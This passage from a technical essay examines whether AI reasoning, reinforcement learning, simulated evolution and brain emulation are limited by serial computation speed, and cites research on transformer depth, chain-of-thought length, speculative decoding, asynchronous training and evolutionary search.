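| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Little more, and no concrete example is known |
| Proportional to *n* | Simulate any machine with a fixed number of states |
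| Proportional to *n*² | Tell whether a directed path connects two points in a network |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The last three rows assume small changes to the standard transformer. The last row also has limited practical use, because generating *n*³ tokens for an input of length 1,000 would require a billion passes through the network.

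Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks, with and without a chain of thought. One task, addition modulo a fixed number, is easy to parallelise, and a single layer was enough for its simplest version. The other three were evaluating circuits, squaring a number repeatedly and combining a series of permutations. Networks with a chain of thought needed only a few layers for these three, while networks without one needed many or failed.

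A long series of permutations can be combined in few serial steps. Someone following five cups through a long series of swaps has to watch them in order, but any two consecutive swaps can be combined into a single rearrangement. A parallel scan can therefore combine a thousand swaps in ten rounds. A transformer of fixed depth fails on very long series because it can't add the extra rounds they need.

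Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, measured how much a few extra layers help. In one task, the network finds the previous occurrence of the current symbol, reads the symbol that followed it, and repeats this *k* times. The number of layers it needs is proportional to log *k*, because each layer can double the length of the jumps. The transformers they trained on this task followed the same pattern. A shallow transformer can't do the task efficiently even with a chain of thought, which works one step at a time and so loses the benefit of doubling.

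A transformer may fail in one pass for two reasons, which have different consequences for hardware. If the number of rounds a task needs grows in proportion to the logarithm of its size, a slightly deeper network solves it, and parallel machines run that network well. Serial speed becomes the bottleneck only when the number of rounds grows much faster, as it seems to for P-complete problems.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

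Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) draw a general claim from these results in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They argue that adding parallel computation is not enough for many important tasks, and that further progress requires more serial computation. They call a problem parallel if it has a fast parallel solution in the complexity-theory sense, and inherently serial if it doesn't. They propose that inherently serial problems include predicting cellular automata and moving bodies, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions.

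The argument that some systems must be simulated step by step is strongest for cellular automata. In one of these, Rule 110, eight simple rules determine how each cell in a row changes, based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Mathematicians have proved that Rule 110 can simulate any computer, so a general shortcut for predicting it would also be a shortcut for a vast range of other computations. Idealised billiard balls can simulate a computer too.

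The argument about mathematics is weaker. Liu and colleagues point out that a school word problem is a graph of quantities, each computed from others, much like an arithmetic circuit. But complexity theory describes how difficulty grows as problems get larger. The problems in GSM8K, the school mathematics collection they use as an example, take about two to eight steps, far fewer than the number of layers in a large network. Evidence that mathematics needs long serial computation would have to come from much harder problems, where most of the effort may go into searching for an approach, and parts of that search can run in parallel.

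They sort the common designs as follows. "Feedforward" means that each layer runs once and the model doesn't read its own output.

| Design | Parallel? | Can solve inherently serial problems? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward multilayer network | Yes | No |
| Feedforward transformer | Yes | No |
| Feedforward linear recurrence, such as Mamba | Yes | No |
| Recurrent network | No | Yes |
| Network with repeated layers | No | Yes |
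| Chain of thought | No | Yes |
| Diffusion model with a TC⁰ network | Not so far | No |

ParaRNN's shortcut for some recurrent networks doesn't refute the table, because it saves no steps in the worst case.

The last row is the new result. A diffusion model starts with random noise and runs the same network many times, removing a little noise on each pass, until an image or text remains. Liu and colleagues prove that these passes add only a fixed amount of depth, even though they run one after another. Their proof builds on an earlier result that the error after *T* passes is at most proportional to *d*/*T*, where *d* measures how many independent ways the output can vary. If the output is a single token, *d* doesn't depend on the length of the question, so a fixed number of passes brings the error below any chosen level. Since each pass is shallow, the whole computation is still shallow.

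Measurements fit this result. Liu and colleagues cite work in which image quality stopped improving at about 300 passes, and a language model did about as well with 32 passes as with 1,024. The theorem doesn't apply, however, if the variety of possible outputs grows with the problem, so it might not cover a diffusion model that writes out long intermediate working. It also assumes that the network has learned to remove noise accurately.

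Liu and colleagues also qualify the hypothesis with the same caveats about worst cases and approximate answers that apply to P-completeness. They add that for problems harder than polynomial time, the exponential total work matters more than the length of the chain. Given these exceptions, only experiments can settle how much serial computation useful reasoning takes.

### One long chain or many short ones

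A developer with a budget of 32,000 tokens can have a model write one chain of that length, or have it write 32 chains of 1,000 tokens and take a vote on the answers. If the long chain gives better answers, reasoning depends on serial speed, but if voting does as well, developers can add more processors without making each one faster.

In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to reason for a requested number of tokens. In one version, the model earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.3 points for every 1,000 tokens by which it missed the target. Across targets from 512 to 3,600 tokens, its accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the length. Liu and colleagues used that data to compare longer chains of reasoning with votes over shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. The longer chains did better on average across four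 sets of mathematics problems.

Even the longest of these chains is short for a reasoning model. Aggarwal and Welleck started from a model that had trained with up to 24,000 tokens of text, so their comparison covers the range in which the model may have had too few tokens to finish its calculations.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 worked examples, then forced it to reason for longer. Whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, their program suppressed the stop signal and added the word "Wait". The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. The benefit levelled off after about six forced continuations, and too many could leave the model repeating itself.

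Muennighoff and colleagues also report that voting could not match the longer chains, and Liu and colleagues cite this in support of their hypothesis. The support is weak because the votes came from the original model, which scored only 27% on the AIME before its training on the worked examples. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of longer chains from the effect of the training.

Other experiments favoured parallel answers. In *Scaling over Scaling* (2025), a model with 1.5 billion weights scored 30.0% on the 2024 AIME. Producing 32 answers in parallel raised this to 53.3%, while using the same budget for sequential reasoning left it at 30.0%. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) found that parallel answers raised the chance that at least one answer was right much more than repeated revision did. That helps only if something can recognise the right answer,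 such as a proof checker or a set of software tests.

Both sets of results make sense if a chain needs a certain minimum length. Suppose a problem requires ten yes-or-no decisions, each depending on the one before. A short chain that has to guess them all will get them right on average once in 1,024 attempts, while a long enough chain can work them out every time. *Let Me Think!* (2025) proves a similar exponential advantage for longer chains on the task of deciding which points in a network are connected. In its experiments, however, the benefit of longer chains diminished, and once the chains were long enough, adding parallel ones used tokens better.

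Extra length can even be a sign that an answer is wrong. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared chains of reasoning that a model had written for the same question. The longest chains were less accurate than randomly chosen ones by 5.4 to 18.8 percentage points on average, depending on the model. This doesn't show that length causes mistakes, because a model that has made a mistake probably also writes more. Either way, a system could start several chains at once and use the first few to finish, which would save time without reducing accuracy.

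Generating answers in parallel also has limits. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. A hundred attempts give a 63% chance when *p* is 1%, but when *p* is one in a million, the same chance takes about a million attempts. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that parallel methods level off for this reason once a model has solved the easier problems, and that further progress needs more computation on individual answers. When the final answer is chosen by vote, more attempts can also hurt, because a wrong answer that is more common than the right one becomes more certain to win.

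Newer methods combine parallel and sequential steps. In recursive self-aggregation, a model writes several chains of reasoning at once, reads them, writes improved ones and repeats. *SPIRAL* (2026) found that this method used parallel computation better than voting did. Single chains stopped improving, while voting and aggregation kept improving with much more computation. The critical path of such a method is the length of one chain times the number of rounds, so it can use many processors while still working sequentially.

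*Parallel-Probe* (2026) saves tokens by comparing chains while the model is still writing them. On two small models, it was at least as accurate as ordinary voting for the same or a smaller budget. A method that looked at each chain separately did worse than ordinary voting.

The best mixture probably depends on the task. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) argues that earlier comparisons don't show users which method suits which kind of work. It compares single answers, parallel answers and self-revision on 350 tasks, using up to four times the computation of a single answer. The tasks differ in how much feedback they give and in whether the model can undo its actions. For example, a mathematician can discard a failed proof, but once an agent has sent an email, it is too late to vote on whether to send it.

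### Repeating layers instead of writing tokens

A model can also do more serial work without generating more tokens. A looped transformer sends its internal values through the same group of layers several times before it produces a token. If ten layers run ten times, the network has the depth of 100 layers but stores only the weights of ten. It can run more loops for harder problems.

Looping uses processors better than a chain of thought does. Each loop updates all positions of the input at once, so tasks like the *k*-step search need only a few rounds. A chain of thought adds one token at a time, and each token carries much less information than the network's internal values. But the loops have to run in order, and a looped model takes as long to produce a token as an ordinary model of the same effective depth, unless its smaller set of weights fits into faster memory.

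Interest in these models has grown quickly. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) cites more than a dozen papers from that year. The basic question is how a repeated pass compares with an additional layer that has its own weights, and *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) addresses it. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* reports encouraging results on this question, though for a related design.

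### How long a token takes

Comparisons at equal token budgets leave out waiting time. At 20 milliseconds per token, a machine that runs 32 chains of 3,000 tokens in parallel finishes in one minute, while a single chain with the same total of 96,000 tokens takes 32 minutes.

The 20-millisecond figure comes from Ege Erdil, one of the two researchers who calculated the latency limits on training. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, he objects to comparing the clock rate of a graphics processor, about a billion cycles per second, with the firing rate of brain cells, at most about a hundred times per second. No useful step in a language model takes only one clock cycle. On an A100, even the smallest matrix product takes 4.5 microseconds, the figure used in the training estimate, and one large enough to make good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds. A model with 100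 layers and two products per layer must do 200 of these larger products in sequence for each token, which takes about 20 milliseconds.

| | Smallest product | Good use of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix product | 4.5 microseconds | 100 microseconds |
| One token | 0.9 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds |
| Tokens per second in one chain | about 1,100 | 50 |
| Chain of 100,000 tokens | 90 seconds | 33 minutes |

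In this estimate, Erdil counts only the products in the feedforward part of each layer. He assumes that attention runs at the same time, which some models allow; otherwise, the number of steps roughly doubles. He also leaves out communication between chips, which by the later training estimate would turn the 90 seconds into three minutes. Attention also gets slower as the chain grows, because each new token must take more earlier tokens into account. The left-hand column is therefore a lower limit for this chip, and a large model wouldn't reach it in practice.

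An A100 runs at up to 1.41 billion cycles per second, so 0.9 milliseconds is about 1.3 million cycles and 20 milliseconds is about 28 million. Nearly all of this time goes into starting operations, moving data and doing arithmetic that more hardware could share. Engineers can therefore make chains of thought much faster even if clock rates never rise again. A conventional serial program has no comparable room for speedup, because it already completes a step every few cycles.

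### Shortening the delay

Reading the weights from memory accounts for much of the delay. An A100 chip can read roughly 2 trillion bytes and perform roughly 300 trillion operations per second. For a model with 10 billion weights of two bytes each, reading all the weights takes about 10 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token, at about two operations per weight, takes about 0.07 milliseconds. Each weight the chip reads can be used for many users at once, so it could generate a token for each of about 150 users in those 10 milliseconds. With only one user, more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity is idle.

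Speculative decoding uses this spare capacity to speed up a single chain. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as it processes known text during training. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, then adds a token of its own. With a suitable rule for accepting guesses, the output has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written every token itself.

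If the large model accepts each guess with probability *a*, independently of the others, and the small model guesses *k* tokens at a time, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) / (1 − *a*).

For *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, this comes to 3.4 tokens per pass. If each guess takes 5% as long as a pass through the large model, the chain runs 2.8 times faster, and the 33 minutes in Erdil's example shrink to 12. Guessing further ahead soon stops helping, since even an unlimited number of guesses would give only five tokens per pass. The large model also processes five positions to produce 3.4 tokens, so it does about 50% more work per token. On a chip already busy with many users, this extra work reduces total output.

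Parallel hardware can speed up a single chain of thought if the computation is reformulated, but speculative decoding speeds it up only by a limited factor. It works best on predictable passages, such as routine algebra or standard program code. When the next steps are hard to predict, the small model that guesses them is wrong more often, and the speedup shrinks.

Some specialized chips reduce the memory delay by holding a model's weights in memory on the chip itself, next to the arithmetic units. Two American companies, Groq and Cerebras, build such chips. Liu and colleagues mention Cerebras's CS-3, whose processor takes up a whole silicon wafer, as an example of the hardware that serial reasoning needs. But on-chip memory takes up far more silicon per byte than ordinary memory chips do, so a large model has to be spread over many processors or wafers. An operator who wants the shortest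 delay also has to keep batches small, which leaves arithmetic units idle and raises the cost of each token.

In the discussion under Erdil's post, an engineer who works on such chips proposed an extreme version of the idea, with a separate multiplier for every weight. A model with 175 billion weights would then need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100 has. Another participant objected that distance would become the limit. A machine with 10¹⁵ multipliers would need about two square kilometres of silicon, and light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, almost as long as an A100 needs for its smallest matrix product. The engineer replied that designers could divide the machine into many small chips with optical links, but signals would still have to travel between layers before each token was finished.

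## Can learning by trial and evolution be sped up with more processors?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring the results and making the actions that scored well more likely. Simulated evolution tries many variants of a program or network, keeps the best and varies them again. In both, a machine can make many attempts at once, which gives the method its width. Its length comes from the steps within an episode (one attempt at a task from start to finish) and from the updates or generations that build on one another. With unlimited processors, training still takes

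updates × (steps per episode × time per step + time per update).

More processors shorten this only if better information from each round lets the program reach its goal in fewer rounds.

### Thousands of robots on one chip

Researchers used to simulate robots on ordinary processors and train the controlling network on graphics processors, copying data between the two at every step. Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2021), in *Isaac Gym*, put the physics, the scoring and the network on a single graphics processor. Their program keeps the positions and speeds of all robots in large tables, so the chip can move thousands of copies forward together. Training times fell sharply:

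| Task | Earlier system | One A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a cube, feedforward network | 30 hours on 6,144 processor cores and 8 graphics processors | about 1 hour |
| The same, LSTM network | 17 hours on the same cluster | about 6 hours |
| Animated figure imitating recorded movements | about 30 hours on 16 cores | about 6 minutes |

The comparison for the hand is rough, because OpenAI, which built the earlier system, reported only one run and used older chips. Still, the improvement came from simulating many hands at once. In another version of the task, 16,384 simulated hands completed at most 150,000 steps per second in total, or about nine per hand. Each step covers a sixtieth of a second, so each hand moved at less than a sixth of real-time speed.

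Such simulators are now standard in robot learning, according to *UniLab* (2026). In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues trained humanoid robots in simulation to walk on rough ground and withstand pushes, then ran the trained controllers on real robots. Training took 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Simulation was often still the bottleneck on uneven terrain, so they used algorithms that reuse stored experience instead of discarding it after each update.

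### When more copies stop helping

Makoviychuk and colleagues also varied the number of copies. For a simulated humanoid, going from 256 to 4,096 copies cut training from about 2.7 hours to 17 minutes. With even more copies, training took longer and the humanoid walked worse. They had kept the amount of data per update constant, so doubling the copies halved the steps each one contributed. At 4,096 copies, each copy contributed 32 steps, about half a second of movement. When they doubled the steps per copy, 8,192 copies trained as fast as 4,096. With 16,384 copies and only 16 steps each, the humanoid still learned to walk, but more slowly.

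Starting all copies together causes another problem, because each update then uses data from only one part of the task. In a block-stacking test, *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that ordinary training stopped getting faster beyond about 1,024 copies. With staggered starts, training time kept falling beyond 6,000 copies.

Both experiments used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm in this field. PPO collects experience with the current network, then makes a series of small weight changes while limiting how much the network's behaviour can change. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) found that PPO often stalls because it changes the behaviour too much based on too little data. The network then jumps around a good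 solution without settling on it. Using more copies of the environment for each update reduces the noise. In a varied two-dimensional physics world, PPO with standard settings stopped improving before 10 billion steps, while a run with over a million copies kept improving up to a trillion.

A trillion steps shared among a million copies is only a million steps per copy, so the simulation has a short critical path for its size. But Beukman and colleagues got the best results by keeping the number of examples per weight change fixed and making more changes in each round. The total number of changes for a given amount of experience then stays the same however many copies produced it. Running more copies therefore removes the wait for the simulator but doesn't shorten the chain of weight changes. In ordinary training, too, the critical batch size limits how far that chain can be shortened.

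More experience also doesn't always lead to more learning. *JAXtari* (2026), which runs up to 8,192 copies of Atari games at once, reports that on many games learning levels off well before 100 million steps. On those games, a faster simulator mostly helps the agent reach the plateau sooner.

### Can many short episodes replace a long one?

"The Serial Scaling Hypothesis", by Liu and colleagues, argues that reinforcement learning requires serial computation that no simulator can remove. To improve its behaviour, a program needs to estimate the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode. The reward at step 1,000 depends on the state at that step, and in general finding that state requires simulating the 999 steps before it. Running a million episodes in parallel reduces random variation in the estimate. But if every episode stops at step 100, the estimate leaves out later rewards,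 however many episodes are run. Without unbiased estimates, the usual proofs that the program will find the best policy (rule for choosing actions) no longer hold.

Liu and colleagues mention getting around this by guessing entire episodes at random and checking all their steps in parallel. But the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the episode's length. If each step had ten equally likely outcomes, a 20-step episode would take about 10²⁰ guesses.

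The argument is sound for finding the best policy in the worst case, but practical systems rarely need that. They cut episodes into segments and use a second network, the value function, to estimate the rewards after each segment. The estimate is biased, especially early in training, yet the simulated hands learned to turn the cube with segments of only eight steps. Liu and colleagues accept that truncated estimates can be good enough. Truncation is riskier when an early decision has much later consequences that the value function has not learned to predict, as in a long software project where a bad early design causes problems hours later. The value function must also keep learning as the policy changes, so it replaces some serial simulation with serial learning.

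### A deeper network against a wider one

Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) as support. A simulated humanoid had to reach a given place without any reward along the way. A network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 2,048 units. (Liu and colleagues report 4,096 units for the wide network.) With 64 layers, the humanoid spent 649 of 1,000 time steps near its goal, compared with about 13 with four layers, but training took 11 hours instead of 1.5.

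The gain depends strongly on the learning method. Wang and colleagues used contrastive learning, in which the network learns to tell which future states belong to the same episode as a given action. Two widely used alternatives, SAC and TD3, gained nothing from more than four layers. Contrastive learning also gained little when it was trained on a fixed collection of old episodes.

The experiment shows that width can be a poor substitute for depth in a network. But it is weak evidence about serial speed, because eight layers are still very few and the deep network needed far fewer weights than the wide one. A graphics processor runs either network easily. The experiment also kept the episodes at 1,000 steps, so it doesn't test whether the humanoid would have learned more from longer ones.

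### Training agents on ten-hour tasks

Episode length matters much more for language-model agents. Suppose a company trains an agent on software tasks that take it 10 hours each, and the training needs 1,000 successive updates. If each update waits for a fresh set of episodes, the run takes 10,000 hours, or about 417 days, even with a million copies of the agent working in parallel.

This kind of waiting is already a problem for much shorter tasks. According to *DORA* (2026), the next round of ordinary (synchronous) training can't begin until every episode of the last one has finished, so one slow episode holds up all the processors. Asynchronous training avoids this by having some processors keep running episodes while others update the model. An update may therefore use episodes from slightly older versions of the model. DORA allows this data to be at most *K* versions old.

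In the ten-hour example, a limit of *K* versions lets the developer make *K* + 1 updates during each episode, provided that there are enough processors for *K* + 1 overlapping sets of episodes:

| Versions behind (*K*) | Updates per 10 hours | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 417 days |
| 9 | 10 | 42 days |
| 99 | 100 | 4 days |

These figures leave out the time for the updates. They also hold only if 1,000 updates are still enough, which becomes doubtful further down the table. In the last row, each episode comes from an older version of the model, which has since gone through another tenth of its training.

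A developer can correct for the age of the data by weighting each episode by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. These weights become extreme over long episodes. If the current model is only 0.1% more likely to choose each of 10,000 tokens, the episode's weight is 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 22,000, and a few such episodes can dominate an update. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this effect and proves that a version of training with limits on the weights still converges under random delays. *GAC* (2026) reports that large delays destabilise a common training method.

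It is not yet clear how much training on outdated episodes hurts performance in practice. *Part II* (2025), which describes an asynchronous system called ROLL Flash, claims substantial speed-ups without a loss of performance. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes ageing while an episode runs from ageing while it waits in a queue. Better scheduling can shorten the queue, and the paper's system also rejects episodes that have become too outdated. With ten-hour episodes, though, most of the ageing would probably happen while they run. The tests in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* used reasoning problems, so they provide little evidence about tasks of that length.

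Developers can also divide a ten-hour task into ten parts and score each separately. If the agent can start every part from a saved state, the parts can run at the same time, so a round takes one hour and the whole run takes 42 days, with no outdated data. But someone then has to judge whether an hour of work has laid a good basis for the next nine, which brings back the bias in short episodes. Learning from long episodes can therefore be sped up by reformulating it, but it then relies on either older data or less reliable scores.

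### Robots and laboratories

Scheduling cannot make physical processes run faster. If a real robot needs a minute for each attempt, 10,000 successive updates take about a week, whether one robot practises or a thousand. A biologist whose cell cultures take a week to grow can run about 50 successive experiments a year. A thousand laboratories can test a thousand variations each week, but they must still wait a week for the results before using them to choose the next experiment.

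Simulation avoids the wait for physical trials only where it is accurate enough. Seo and colleagues describe robot development as a cycle in which engineers train in simulation, test the result on the robot, find an error in the simulation, correct it and train again. With training down to 15 minutes, the physical test may well take longer than the computation. Biology and much of chemistry have no simulator that could replace most experiments. Where each trial has to happen in reality and depends on the one before, more processors don't speed up learning by trial much, and faster serial processors wouldn't either.

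### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies are a simple form of simulated evolution for neural networks. The program makes many copies of a network, adds small random changes to the weights of each and runs every copy through a complete episode. It then moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well. If *θ* stands for the weights, *ε*ᵢ for the random change to copy *i* and *F*ᵢ for its score, the rule is

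*θ* ← *θ* + *α* / (*n* × *σ*) × (*F*₁*ε*₁ + … + *F*ₙ*ε*ₙ),

where *n* is the number of copies, *σ* the size of the random changes and *α* the size of the update. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, made this easy to distribute. Every processor knows which random numbers the others use, so they only have to send each other the scores instead of millions of weights.

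Using evolution strategies, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in about 11 hours on 18 cores and in 10 minutes on 1,440, which is about 66 times faster with 80 times as many cores. Across 51 Atari games, an hour of training on 720 processors beat a day of training with a standard reinforcement learning method on 23 and did worse on 28. Evolution strategies used about three times as much game experience as the standard method, but each step took less computation because the program didn't have to calculate gradients.

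The lead in training time didn't last. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reported training a humanoid to run in under 20 minutes with one GPU and one CPU core, and Isaac Gym later needed less than four minutes. The tasks weren't identical, but researchers had clearly found a cheaper way to use parallel hardware for reinforcement learning.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, report the first successful use of evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of weights. Many researchers had thought this impossible, because random changes to so many weights should rarely be in a useful direction. Salimans and colleagues had already argued that the number of weights matters less than the number of independent directions that affect the score. A model that has already learned language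 may need to change in relatively few of those directions.

Evolution strategies suit long episodes in one respect, because they use only the total score and the noise in their updates doesn't grow with the number of steps. But each update still has to wait for the episodes to end, so 1,000 updates on ten-hour tasks would take the same 417 days.

### Why a larger population cannot replace generations

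Evolution accumulates gains because each generation starts from what the last one achieved. If offspring's scores vary around their parent's in a bell curve and only the best one reproduces, the best of 1,000 is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the parent, and the best of a million is 4.9. Having a thousand times as many candidates increases the gain per generation about 1.5 times, which would cut 100 million generations to about 67 million.

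Larger populations speed up evolution more when progress depends on one rare mutation than when it depends on a series of them. If a mutation happens once in a billion births, it appears about a thousand times sooner in a population of a billion than in a population of a million. But if ten such mutations are each useful only once the previous ones are in place, getting all ten in one generation would take about 10⁹⁰ births.

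Experiments with *E. coli* suggest that some adaptations depend on accumulated mutations, and that the number of generations they take can be misleading. Richard Lenski has followed twelve populations of the bacteria since 1988. After about 31,500 generations, one of them evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. When his colleague Zachary Blount restarted evolution from frozen ancestors, the ability reappeared only in bacteria from later generations, which suggests that earlier mutations had prepared the way. In 2016, however, another group selected directly for growth on citrate and got bacteria with this ability within about 100 generations.

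The first nervous systems appeared roughly 600 million years ago. If generations since then had averaged six years, the line leading to humans would contain 100 million of them. The real number is probably higher because most early ancestors were small and short-lived. Simulating 100 million generations would take about three years at one second each, or about 11,000 years at one hour each.

An hour is not a pessimistic figure. If a computer simulates a millisecond of an animal's life in a microsecond, which would be very fast for a brain of any size, an hour covers 42 days of life and a second covers 17 minutes. That may be enough to select reflexes, but it leaves little time for an animal to grow up and learn from experience.

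### Do estimates of evolution's computation hide a serial limit?

In 2012 the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined an argument that human-level AI is feasible because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Engineers can plan ahead, so they should be able to do it too, if necessary by running an evolutionary search on computers. The main objection they discuss is a selection effect: observers can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so its appearance on Earth doesn't show that it was likely. Evolution might have failed on nearly every other suitable planet. Shulman and Bostrom found some evidence against extreme luck in the separate evolution of cleverness in octopuses, crows and apes, although this is weaker evidence about the final step to human intelligence.

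Shulman and Bostrom also estimated that rerunning a billion years of nervous system evolution within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used a similar idea to forecast when transformative AI would become affordable. For her "evolution anchor", she estimated a total of about 10⁴¹ operations, and she gave this estimate a weight of 10% among several.

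Taken literally, both figures leave out a serial limit. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year means running a billion times faster than life. A model neuron that updates every millisecond of simulated time would have to update every picosecond of real time, while one cycle of a 5 GHz processor takes 200 picoseconds. At a microsecond per update, the rerun would take a million years, however many processors shared the work. Cotra's total has the same gap, because being able to pay for 10⁴¹ operations by a given date doesn't mean a machine could finish them in the right order by then.

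For now, the total computation required is a bigger obstacle than the serial limit, at about 200 trillion times Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. Neither estimate for evolution was meant as a plan for copying it step by step. Natural selection favored survival and reproduction, acted mostly on insects and worms, and often left species almost unchanged for millions of years. Engineers could select for intelligence directly, start from networks that already learn well, and drop failed candidates early. The citrate experiments suggest that direct selection can cut the number of generations by a factor of hundreds, at least for a single trait, but whether a similar reduction is possible for intelligence is unknown. The serial limit stalls a literal rerun of evolution, while a search that needs only thousands of generations can keep gaining from parallel hardware. The limit therefore weakens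 the argument that rerunning evolution would produce intelligence far more than it weakens the argument that intelligence can be built.

### Letting a language model propose the mutations

Replacing random mutations with changes proposed by a language model can reduce the number of generations needed. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, keeps a collection of scored programs. It prompts a language model to improve on some of the better ones, tests the new program automatically, and adds it to the collection if it does well. The model was trained on a great deal of code, so it can change several connected parts of a program at once, where random mutation would almost always break the program.

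AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from the language model, while its predecessor FunSearch used millions. Better language models and more information in each request also contributed to this reduction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smarter mutations.

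Even with more processors, an evolutionary search has to test each idea before it can build on it. If a full test takes an hour, 1,000 successive improvements take about six weeks. AlphaEvolve can score many programs in parallel and discard weak ones after a quick first test, but it only works on problems where a computer can measure success.

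## Could a brain be simulated on processors that no longer get faster?

Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain, but engineers who could copy a brain wouldn't have to repeat that process. Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in fine detail and using the scan to build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a roadmap for this, drawn up after a workshop in Oxford. The route is attractive because nobody has to understand how intelligence works. Engineers need to know what the brain's parts do and how they connect, and the intelligence should follow.

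An emulation has to reproduce the internal processes that cause the brain's behaviour, while a simulation in the strict sense only has to match the behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it was gone.

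### How much detail a copy needs

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum effects. The table gives their estimates for a human brain at every level they estimated except level 7. Spikes are the brief electrical pulses that neurons send each other.

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second of brain time | Steps per second of brain time | Time per step in real time |
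|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 100 | 10 milliseconds |
| 4 | Single neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 1 millisecond |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 100 microseconds |
| 6 | Also concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 100 microseconds |
| 8 | Also proteins and their states | 10²⁷ | 10,000 | 100 microseconds |
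| 9 | Also where proteins sit in the cell | 10³⁰ | 1 million | 1 microsecond |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 10¹⁵ | 1 femtosecond |

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. The plan assumes that there is a level below which a simpler rule can replace all the detail without changing what the brain does. If small molecular events regularly changed the brain's behaviour, no model above the molecular level would be an emulation.

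By these rough estimates, the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI gives for training Grok 4 would be enough to simulate a brain for about 16 years at level 4 or about 14 hours at level 5.

Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated when a million dollars would buy enough computing power for level 4. Their estimate was 2019 if supercomputers kept improving at their historical rate, and 2042 if progress followed ordinary computers. The earlier date has passed without such a machine. Fugaku, a Japanese national supercomputer that cost far more than a million dollars, performs about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, a little under half of what level 4 requires.

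### Neurons in parallel, time steps in order

In the simplest common model of a spiking neuron, the voltage *v* drifts back towards its resting value while incoming spikes push it up or down. For steps of length Δ, the rule is

*v*(*t* + Δ) = *v*(*t*) + (Δ/*τ*) × (*v*_rest − *v*(*t*)) + input(*t*),

where *τ* sets how quickly the voltage drifts back. If *v* passes a threshold, the neuron sends a spike to its neighbours and its voltage resets. Every neuron's new voltage depends only on values from the step before, so a machine with enough processors can update all the neurons at once. But it can't start on the next step until it knows which neurons have just fired.

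A parallel scan could combine many steps if the rule were a linear recurrence, but the threshold makes it nonlinear. The Newton method from ParaRNN doesn't look promising either, because it needs smooth slopes and a spike is an abrupt jump. It also works best when small disturbances die out, but they grow in chaotic dynamics, which Sandberg and Bostrom consider very plausible in the brain.

Some programs update a neuron only when it receives a spike. This saves little computation in a densely connected brain. A neuron with 10,000 inputs that each fire once a second receives a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average, so the program has to update it about as often as it would with fixed steps of that length.

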